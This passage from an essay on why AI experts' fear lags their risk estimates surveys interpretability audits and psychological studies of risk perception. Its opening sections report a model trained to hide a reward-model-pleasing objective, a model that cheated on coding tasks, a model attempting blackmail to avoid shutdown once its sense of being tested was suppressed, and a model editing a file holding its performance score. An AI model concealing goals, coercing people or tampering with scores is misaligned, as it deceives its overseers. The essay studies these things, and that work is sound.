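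Repetition can mislead someone who works with models every day. If she treated 100 harmless-looking sessions as 100 independent pieces of evidence, she would multiply her odds by 0.99 a hundred times and arrive at a credence of about 8%. But the sessions aren't independent. If the danger isn't visible in the weights the first time she looks, it won't be visible later either, so the hundredth look adds almost nothing to the first. Repeating a real test has the same weakness when a dangerous model that passes once would pass again.

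### What the tools can find

Researchers have tools that can detect much more than the unaided eye. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues reported a blind audit, in which teams examined a model without knowing what its makers had done to it. The makers had trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain fixed biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model had also learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. When asked for a banana bread recipe, for example, it tended to add chocolate. The audit compared teams with "black-box" access, who could study only the model's behaviour, with teams with "white-box" access, who could also look inside the model.

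Amodei, evidently describing this exercise, writes that multiple teams found the problem and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. So people can find a concealed objective in a large model. But the teams knew they were looking for a fault and had no fault-free model to examine as well, so the exercise can't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

Anthropic used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to get around superposition by searching for combinations of units that together correspond to one concept. It found more than 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3% by then. He would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to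 ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might come sooner.

A newer tool reads out words. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), introduce what they call the Jacobian lens. They take the activations in a middle layer of a model and calculate how a small change in each of them would alter the activations in the last layer, at that point in the text and at later ones. Averaging the results over 1,000 prompts gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new set of activations, h, they compute

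scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers, W is the part of the model that turns its last layer into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and "softmax" converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The top of the list shows which words those activations generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test of whether the words shown by the lens influence the answer or are only a by-product. The researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

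Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. At the start of its answers to ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An older technique, the logit lens, found neither word in the same places. It skips the averaging and treats every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates.

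Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become misaligned more broadly. One prompt asked for a program that checks credit card numbers. When the model had written only the word "I", the lens showed words such as "code" and "request" for an untouched version and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the cheating version. The difference held across 40 ordinary coding prompts, and later safety training reduced it without removing it. The lens showed no difference on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation would have passed the model. The researchers also knew what they had planted, and they counted words from their own list about deception.

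In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model, was handling a company's email when it learned that an executive was having an affair and would shut the model down that day. While the model read the messages, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and eventually "murder", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

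A model can therefore get a perfect record in a behavioural test partly because it recognized the test, so someone who saw only the 180 refusals would have been too reassured. Seeing only the word "murder" might have caused too much alarm, because the unaltered model did nothing wrong and, even with the patterns suppressed, it mostly refused on ethical grounds. Flake's caution is useful here, since the lens can show only that certain activations make certain words more likely, which falls far short of showing an intention to murder.

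In 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody could yet catch models "red-handed" having deceitful thoughts in real-world conditions. The lens has since brought researchers closer to doing so. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors asked it to improve a system's performance score, and the model instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model typed the false values. But this happened during an audit rather than ordinary use, and anyone who read the record of the model's actions could have seen the edit without the lens.

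The lens can also miss things. It handles only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, the patterns it picks up account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The model does most things, such as writing grammatical sentences, without using these patterns, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might not use them either if the model had practised it enough. Neel Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Theoretical results also show that no method can determine in advance how every possible program will behave, and that a skilled saboteur can hide some behaviours so well that inspection has no practical chance of finding them.

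The planted cases show that the lens can separate some misaligned models from sound ones whose weights look the same. They don't provide real values for the 60% and the 5% in the example above. To measure those, researchers would need many models, including some that were dangerous in ways nobody had planted, and a way of knowing afterwards which ones were dangerous.

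## Laboratory studies of how people feel and calculate risk

Looking at a model's weights gives a researcher almost no reason to change her estimate of the danger. If that estimate is already high, it is unclear why she doesn't feel the danger. Psychologists were studying similar mismatches decades before chatbots existed, using electric shocks, gambles, questions about nuclear power and a room full of smoke. Hardly any of their volunteers knew much about AI, so the experiments can suggest possible explanations for her reaction and what to look for, but they can't confirm those explanations.

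### Feelings, pictures and probabilities

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argue that people facing a risk calculate how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and at the same time feel fear, worry or dread. Each response influences the other, but fear also depends on things that barely affect the calculation, such as how vividly a person can imagine the outcome and how soon it will arrive. When the two conflict, fear often determines what the person does. Slovic and Peters (2006), in *Risk Perception and Affect*, call the emotional response "risk as feelings" and the calculation "risk as analysis", which roughly match intuitive and considered judgement.

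People's willingness to buy insurance depends partly on how vividly they can picture the risk. In a 1993 study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance covering death from "all possible causes", although the second policy includes everything in the first. Floods are harder to picture, and insurers struggle to sell flood policies even at heavily subsidized prices. People who know a flood victim buy more flood insurance than people who don't, even when both groups think a flood equally likely.

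Fear seems to be weaker when a threat is further away in time. One experimenter told volunteers that they would receive a shock in 1, 3 or 12 minutes, and those with longer to wait had slower pulses and reported less anxiety. In another experiment, students could earn $1 by telling a joke to their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds. Nine is a small number, but many people who have agreed to give a speech will recognize the result.

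Feelings can also be insensitive to probability. In experiments with a countdown to a possible shock, a stronger shock raised people's arousal, but the stated chance of receiving it made no difference unless that chance was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which is the same whatever the odds.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, looked for the same insensitivity in what people would pay. They asked participants the most they would pay to avoid a possible $20 loss or a possible brief but painful shock.

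| Chance of the event | Average loss if $20 is at stake | Payment to avoid losing $20 | Payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $19.80 | $18 | $10 |

Suppose a person would pay w(p) × v to avoid an event, where v is what she would pay if the event were certain and w(p) is the weight she gives to its probability p. Dividing her payment at 1% by her payment at 99% cancels v and leaves w(0.01) ÷ w(0.99). If she weighted probabilities at face value, this ratio would be about 0.01. The participants' ratio was 1 ÷ 18, or about 0.06, for the money and 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7, for the shock. Standard theories of choice assume that w is the same whatever the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee suggest that this may be true when people compare sums of money but false when one outcome stirs much more feeling than another.

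Another experiment in the same paper did not replicate. Forty people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people, and 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the shock experiment, and FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any of the paper's studies. The payments in the table therefore have no direct replication, and the failure of the kiss experiment to replicate is a reason to trust the theory less.

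In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students how much extra they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, including fever and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of drugs that carried different chances of side effects. They also faced the same choices with each side effect replaced by a loss of the amount they would have paid to avoid it. For example, a student might pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. If drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever, her average loss is 3 francs, and if drug B has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, her average loss is 2.50. Drug B is better on average, but if she ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome, she will choose A. Students picked the option with the better average in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. In a later study,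 Pachur and colleagues tracked what people looked at and found that they attended less to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

Strong feeling may not be why people neglect probability, however. A fever is more upsetting than a sum of money, but it also isn't a number. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that people can easily multiply $20 by 10% but have no obvious way to multiply a fever by 10%. This matters for AI because a researcher who feels nothing about extinction should handle its probability fairly well if strong feeling causes the neglect, but badly if the cause is that extinction isn't a number.

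The risk-as-feelings account also predicts that people will be too afraid of unlikely disasters, because a vivid outcome frightens them almost as much at 1% as at 99%. It can explain an AI expert who is too calm only if the catastrophe isn't vivid to her. Carlsmith's whirling knives and Harris's missing photograph suggest that it often isn't. An expert without a vivid picture could double her estimate, as Carlsmith did, and notice no change in how she felt, while one with a clear picture would be afraid at both estimates. If two researchers both put the probability at 10%, the one who expects the catastrophe in 2030 should be more frightened than the one who expects it in 2070. These predictions haven't been tested on AI researchers. Testing them would require asking the same people for a probability, a date, a description of what they imagine and a rating of their fear.

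### Liking, dread and the unknown

A person who relies on the affect heuristic judges a thing's risks and benefits by whether it feels good or bad. People tend to rate activities they like as having high benefits and low risks, and those they dislike as the reverse, even though dangerous activities tend to be useful, since people tolerate a danger only if they get something in return.

Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tried to explain the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In their first study, they had people rate activities under time pressure. This strengthened the inverse relation, as expected if people who lack time to reason rely on how much they like an activity. In the second, they gave people a text about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, to see whether ratings of the other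 would change too.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated Finucane's second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a text about each, and rated them again. One text, meant to make natural gas seem less useful, explained that it can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. Most of the original result held up. Reading about high risks lowered people's ratings of the benefits, and reading about high benefits lowered their ratings of the risks. But reading that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane showed that feelings caused these changes. Someone could reason, without any emotion, that a badly designed technology is probably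 both dangerous and useless.

If the heuristic works as Finucane and colleagues think, an engineer who loves working on AI will judge it safer than an equally informed person who dislikes it. As with Bengio's attachment to his research, this alone would not create a gap between her fear and her estimate of the risk, because both would fall. A gap would appear only if she estimated the risk another way, such as by assigning a probability to each step of an argument, while her fear still depended on how much she liked the work. Nobody knows whether experts' liking for AI affects their estimates less than their fears. An experimenter could find out by measuring both in AI researchers before and after they read an article about new medicines discovered with AI. Judging by the exception that Efendic and colleagues found, an article claiming that the benefits are exaggerated would not frighten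 anyone.

Researchers can measure felt risk and judged likelihood separately, and a survey from the start of the COVID-19 epidemic suggests that the difference may matter. For *Risk Perception and Protective Behaviors During the Rise of the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Savadori and Lauriola (2021) surveyed 572 Italians on 13 March 2020, two days after the government announced a national lockdown. They asked people how fearful and vulnerable they felt, and separately how likely they thought they were to catch the virus. Those who felt more at risk reported more handwashing and cleaning. Those who thought infection more likely reported keeping away from others more, but not more cleaning. The respondents' average age was 26, and a survey on a single day can't show whether the feeling came before the washing. Still, a questionnaire that asked AI researchers only for a probability would miss how at risk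 they feel and how that feeling relates to what they do.

Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked laypeople to rate hazards on qualities such as whether those exposed can control the danger. They found that the ratings largely reflected two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and frightening. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to do harm. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reports that the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated one of the original questionnaires online and reported in 2016 that they found broadly the same two dimensions.

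This scheme predicts that people should find an AI catastrophe terrifying, because it would be uncontrollable, worldwide and new, and nobody could see it coming by looking at a model's weights. Yet some people report feeling calm about it. Part of the explanation may be that one of the ratings used to measure the dread dimension is how much people dread the hazard. A high score therefore records the feeling more than it explains it, and someone who feels no dread of AI will rate it low on that item even if she considers it uncontrollable.

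Unfamiliarity may do more to separate experts from everyone else. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* (Sax and Doran, 2024) describes research on ambiguity aversion, the tendency to rate a technology as riskier when information about it is missing or conflicting. In Sax and Doran's earlier work, people who already disliked ambiguity were more likely to rate several technologies as high risk when the information was incomplete. An engineer who uses language models all day no longer finds them as strange. If their unfamiliarity frightened her, she should become calmer with practice, even if she has learned nothing about how more capable models will behave.

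Slovic reports that specialists in risk assessment mostly ignored dread and rated hazards by the number of people they killed each year. This doesn't settle how AI experts would feel about an AI catastrophe, because his group questioned only 15 specialists and such a catastrophe has no annual death toll. Without one, AI experts might rate the risk at zero or rely on dread like everyone else. Finding out would require surveying them.

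Sax and Doran describe "psychological numbing", in which people are moved by one person's death but barely register the difference between 500 deaths and 600. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as a disaster with a million victims, and nobody would be born afterwards. If numbing extends that far, we would expect a researcher who concludes that AI could kill everybody to feel hardly any worse than if it could kill only a million people. This is also untested, though a questionnaire would be enough to test it.

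### Learning the odds by trial

In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev published *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave 100 students the same choices between gambles. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half learned about the gambles by clicking two buttons, each of which showed a random result from one gamble. They could click for as long as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real. In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking.

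Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Its main cause is that people who try a gamble only a few times often never see its rare outcome. The typical student clicked about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times per button. Over seven clicks, the chance of never seeing a loss that has a 10% probability is 0.9⁷, or 48%.

If a harmful event has probability p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of never experiencing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 5% chance and 20 occasions, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Of 100 people who each had 20 occasions, about 36 would never experience the event, 38 would experience it once and 26 more than once. The 38 would have observed the true rate, and the 26 might overestimate it. The 36 would treat the danger as absent if they went by experience.

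In a 2018 review, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found the same difference, though its size depended on the kind of gamble. Small samples explained most of the difference, but some remained even when people had seen so many results that luck hardly mattered. The cause of this remaining difference is less clear.

Weber used this research in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to argue that global warming did not frighten people because most of them knew it only from descriptions. Scientists had given them statistics and projections, but experience causes worry more readily than description does, and few people in rich countries had yet suffered harm that they could recognize as climate change. Weber also warned that frightening people has drawbacks, because their capacity for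 worry is limited, so a new fear can push out an old one, and because worried people often take a single precaution and then relax. Her article argues from laboratory findings and surveys, and the lack of alarm could have other explanations, such as people's reluctance to admit that they ought to drive less.

Heatwaves and floods gradually give people experience of climate change, but nobody can gain experience of human extinction this way. No living person has seen it, and that would be true whether past generations had run a tiny risk of it or a large one. Even for a smaller catastrophe that would leave survivors, a long quiet period is a poor guide to the danger. At a risk of 1% a year, a person has a 74% chance of a 30-year career in which nothing happens.

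The engineer's uneventful experience is some evidence about the risk of the systems she has used. After n trials without a disaster, she can be fairly confident that the risk per trial is below about 3 ÷ n, because a higher risk would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no disasters. A thousand uneventful deployments therefore make a risk above 0.3% per deployment unlikely. This calculation holds only if each deployment is like the last. A much more capable model breaks that condition, but her sense of safety may carry over anyway.

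If people learn fear better from experience than from description, a researcher who has watched a model deceive its user should be more afraid than a colleague who has only read the transcript, even when both give the same probability of catastrophe. This would be easy to test but remains untested. The researcher might instead be less afraid, because seeing one incident end harmlessly may lead her to think that such incidents always do.

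### The glass floor

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a glass-floored platform that extends about 20 metres past the canyon's rim. Visitors who pay to walk on it believe that it will hold them, but many tremble anyway. The philosopher Tamar Gendler begins *Alief and Belief* (2008) with this case. She coined "alief" for an automatic response that combines a way of seeing a situation, a feeling about it and an urge to act. The visitor believes that she is safe, but her alief is that she is high up and in danger and ought to get off. The alief responds to the view beneath her feet, not to the evidence about the strength of the glass that informs her belief.

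Gendler also relies on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In a 1986 experiment, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. They then labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide", choosing which got which. They knew both bottles held sugar, but they were less willing to drink from the one labeled as poison. Rozin's group later got a similar result with a label that read "not sodium cyanide", which is weaker support than a replication by outside researchers.

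Some philosophers doubt that alief is a separate kind of mental state. Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Against Alief* (2013) that if aliefs have the sort of content that could explain behavior, they are hard to distinguish from ordinary beliefs. On that view, the trembling visitor holds two conflicting beliefs. The dispute affects how to describe an AI researcher who judges the risk to be serious but feels calm. She might have a hidden belief that AI is safe, and so not fully accept her own estimate, or she might only lack an automatic reaction.

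Her case reverses the one on the Skywalk, because she believes there is a danger but her body reacts as if there were none. She need not have an alief of safety, though, since a column of decimals may set off no response at all, unlike glass over a drop. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss why some dangers provoke fear more readily than others. Humans and other primates seem ready to fear heights, snakes and spiders, even spiders in a cage, whereas guns, cars and cigarettes produce little fear even in people who know the statistics. One explanation is that evolution prepared people for the older dangers, though researchers disagree about how strong the evidence is.

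If this is right, a change in what the researcher sees and hears might frighten her even if it tells her nothing new, whereas an argument will not. Carlsmith felt something shift when he heard an AI answer in a human-sounding voice, as we would expect from the idea of alief, but one person's memory is weak evidence. A proper test would present the same misbehaviour to AI researchers in several forms, perhaps as activations, text and speech, then measure how much they sweat and ask them to estimate the risk. If some forms raised their fear without changing their estimates, that fear would be an alief in Gendler's sense.

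### Far off, later and to someone else

Psychological distance is how remote an event seems in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. According to the construal-level theory of psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, people think about remote events more abstractly. In an experiment they published in 1998, people imagined doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined reading a science fiction book next year tended to describe it as broadening their horizons, while those who imagined reading it tomorrow were more likely to describe it as flipping pages. An AI catastrophe that seems remote should therefore be hard to picture in detail, and by Loewenstein and colleagues' reasoning, it should then cause little fear.

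The evidence for construal level theory now looks weaker than it once did. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found that distance made people's thinking more abstract by roughly half a standard deviation, a respectable effect in psychology. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed these results, correcting for journals' preference for positive findings. They concluded that the earlier literature had substantially overestimated both the size of the effect and the evidence for it.

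The largest test of whether making a threat feel closer changes people's beliefs or behaviour concerned climate change. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The study tested the practical advice that people draw from Liberman and Trope's experiments, though it didn't replicate the experiments themselves. An exercise meant to make climate change feel closer raised belief in it by only 2.3%, which was still the largest increase from any of the 11. None of the interventions persuaded people to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced their effort. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, likewise describe the effects of such attempts on attitudes and behaviour as inconsistent.

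Distance is a weaker explanation for why AI experts feel calm than for why the public does. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within ten years, from a company where her friends work, is close to it in time, place and social connection. The danger is distant only if it seems unlikely to her, and if she thinks catastrophe is improbable, it is partly reasonable for her to be less concerned. Construal-level theory predicts that people like her picture the danger more concretely than outsiders do. No experiment has tested this prediction, and if it is false, distance explains very little of the gap between how serious experts judge the danger to be and how serious it feels to them.

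### A room full of smoke

People decide whether to be afraid partly by looking at one another. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke came through a wall vent. Of the 24 students who were alone, 18 left the room to report it within six minutes. In another version, each student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one student in ten reported it. The others coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their questionnaires.

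Latané and Darley also tested groups of three real participants. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), at least one person would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody did so in only three groups out of eight. Apparently, each student stayed outwardly calm while he checked how the others were reacting, and saw that they looked calm too. Afterwards, students who had not reported the smoke said they had not thought it came from a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a truth gas. These students also denied that the other people in the room had affected them. AI researchers might be just as wrong about why they feel calm.

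The groups were small, but later research supports the general finding. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined experiments with more than 7,000 participants in total and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The effect was weaker when the emergency was clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. A street fight is easier to recognize as an emergency than thin smoke from a vent, and the students stayed in their chairs because they could still tell themselves that the smoke was something other than a sign of fire.

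In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Yudkowsky argued that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, which usually turns out to be a drill or a fault. An alarm is useful mainly because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He predicted that no event would do this for AGI. Experts would still disagree about how far away it was when it was very close, and anyone who reacted early would look odd. He compared this to Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was 50 years away two years before he and his brother achieved it.

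Yudkowsky was mainly explaining why people fail to act, rather than why they feel no fear. A student who rubs his eyes and keeps writing may be frightened but embarrassed to show it, and Latané and Darley recorded whether he left the room, not how he felt. The comparison also assumes that the danger is real. Smoke did fill the room in the experiment, but colleagues at an AI laboratory may be calm because they have investigated the risk and found it harmless. In that case, their calm is reasonable evidence that there is no danger.

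In *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Katja Grace doubts Yudkowsky's claim that fire alarms work mainly by showing everyone that everyone else knows about the danger. She thinks less dramatic things, such as a respectable excuse for acting, can also help people act when those around them hesitate. Events since 2017 give her view some support. Hinton and Bengio have both voiced their alarm in public, so researchers today no longer see only colleagues who look unworried.

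Visible fear doesn't always spread. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys raised in cages had no fear of snakes until they watched another monkey react to one with terror, and then picked up the fear almost at once. But when they saw a tape in which a monkey seemed equally terrified of a flower, they did not learn to fear flowers. Similarly, a colleague's fear of an AI system may have little effect on an engineer who sees the system as only arithmetic. Loewenstein and colleagues also describe fear spreading among people without good cause, as when one person hyperventilates and soon the whole room does.

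If Yudkowsky is right about the mechanism, an AI researcher's fear should depend on how her immediate colleagues behave as well as on the probabilities they state. Moving her from a relaxed team to a worried one would change her mood before it changed her estimate. Nobody has run anything like the smoke experiment with AI researchers, though it would be fairly easy. Each researcher could read the same troubling test results, either alone or beside two colleagues who had agreed to act unconcerned, and then say whether anyone should be told.

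## Experiments on how AI is described and how dangerous it seems

Halvar Flake complained that people make AI seem scary by talking as if it had intentions, and Cynthia Rush took comfort in the thought that AI is only mathematics. If both are right, people should feel less danger when they think of an AI system as a mechanism than when they think of it as an agent. Four recent sets of experiments test parts of this idea. Nearly all the participants were members of the public. They answered questionnaires, so the results show what people say about AI, not how afraid they are.

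### Changing the words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to testing Flake's complaint. They took excerpts from three articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. They made a human-like and a plain version of each, and tried to keep the facts the same. The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the plain version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them". In the plain versions, the researchers replaced verbs that suggest a person and stopped presenting AI as the one doing the work, so a phrase like "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content".

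The 815 participants lived in the United States and had no computing degree or training in AI. Each answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. Four groups read the edited articles. A fifth, of only 97 people, read unedited warnings: an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. The table gives the average change in each group's answers on a five-point scale.

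| What people read | People | Agreement that humans could lose control | Confidence in safety testing | Approval of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
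| Warnings of catastrophe | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Agreement about losing control fell in every group, probably because the later questions were harder to agree with. Beforehand, people considered whether, for example, AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they considered whether humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Only the differences between groups are therefore informative. Human-like wording left people 0.12 points more worried about language models and 0.06 points less worried about recommendation systems, an average of 0.03 points more worried.

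Hou and colleagues judged these differences with a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for two hypotheses:

BF₀₁ = P(data | wording has no effect) ÷ P(data | wording has an effect).

The second probability depends on how large an effect might be, so they assumed a bell curve of possible effects, centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. For losing control, the Bayes factor was 7.14, meaning the data were about seven times as probable if wording made no difference as if it made one. Someone who began with even odds would end up 88% confident that it made none. Of the 13 outcomes they measured, 12 favoured no effect by a factor of at least 3, which they count as moderate evidence. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

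Those figures combine the two technologies. For language models alone, which Flake and Rush were discussing, the Bayes factor for losing control was only 1.94, too low to support a conclusion. It also depends on the assumed size of the effect. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a point, it falls to 1.09, which is no evidence either way. Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, so wording could still have a larger effect on people who see it every day for years.

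After reading the warnings, people were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe, with Bayes factors of about 147,000 and 37 in favour of a change. These results compare the same 97 people before and after reading, without a control group. But the other four groups moved the opposite way on both questions, so answering a second questionnaire probably didn't cause the change.

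The before-and-after result on losing control was inconclusive for the warned group. Their agreement fell by only 0.14 points, while agreement in the other groups, who faced the same harder questions, fell by about 0.54 on average. This suggests the warnings did raise concern, though Hou and colleagues don't report a test of the difference. The subject of the articles may also have mattered, since agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. One of the articles on language models explained that nobody knows exactly how they work, and a later question was whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands.

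### Saying that a system acts by itself

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) varied the facts about an AI rather than the wording used to describe it. In four preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses were recorded in advance, 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary artificial assistant called Corion. One version could turn itself on, and did so when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room. It then gave up its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. Another version could do nothing until someone turned it on. Other descriptions varied sentience, the capacity to sense and feel, so that one Corion enjoyed the breeze and another felt nothing.

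Participants then rated statements, including one that robots and AIs may harm future generations. In the first experiment, those who had read about the autonomous Corion gave ratings 0.28 standard deviations higher (Cohen's d). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read about autonomy would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second experiment, sentience had a similar effect (d = 0.32).

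The third and fourth experiments varied both autonomy and sentience, so their effects could be separated. Autonomy still raised perceived harm, but sentience no longer had a clear effect. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers in the second experiment had assumed a machine with feelings would also act on its own. Those who read about a sentient Corion had rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale, although the description covered only its senses and feelings. If this is right, people feel threatened by a machine's independence but not much by its inner life.

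However, the effect of autonomy was small. It accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings in the third experiment (d of roughly 0.24) and 0.3% in the fourth and largest, which had 1,451 participants (d of roughly 0.11). Autonomy also did not increase support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it, even though people who thought AI more harmful were generally more likely to support bans.

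Participants had noticed the description. In the first experiment, they rated the autonomous Corion 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other 12. But the autonomous Corion used its autonomy only to read about the weather, and the questions about harm concerned AI in general. A description of an assistant that copied itself to another computer to avoid being switched off might well have frightened people more, but it would also have given them a better reason to be frightened.

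### Why independence might matter more than verbs

Participants in these two studies may have been responding to information about what the AI could do, as a considered judgement should. Learning that Corion sets its own goals tells a reader something relevant to how dangerous such machines are, whereas seeing "crafting" in place of "producing" does not. Hou and colleagues changed the verbs and whether AI was the one acting in a sentence, but not what the AI could do. So the difference between the studies can't be simply that people ignore human-like verbs but react when a machine acts alone.

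The evidence that autonomy matters more than human-like wording is also weaker than it looks. Human-like wording made a 0.12-point difference for language models, which is an effect size (d) of about 0.17 by a rough conversion from the reported p-value. The effect of autonomy in the biggest Corion experiment was smaller, at 0.11. The wording result could easily be chance, whereas autonomy raised perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. But the two teams asked different questions, and neither varied both wording and autonomy. A fair comparison would need four versions of one text, describing a system that either acts alone or waits for instructions, in either human-like or plain language.

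### Explaining the mechanism

Neither study shows whether learning how AI works makes people calmer. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) address this more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they repeatedly predict the next word. Another presented them as tools for everyday tasks, and the third as companions that might genuinely connect with people. The three roughly follow Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances.

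Afterwards, participants rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 2.76 for people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 for everyone else. The companion video raised ratings for thinking and emotion, but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The machine video did not change these ratings. A follow-up with 604 new participants nine months later confirmed the effect of the companion video.

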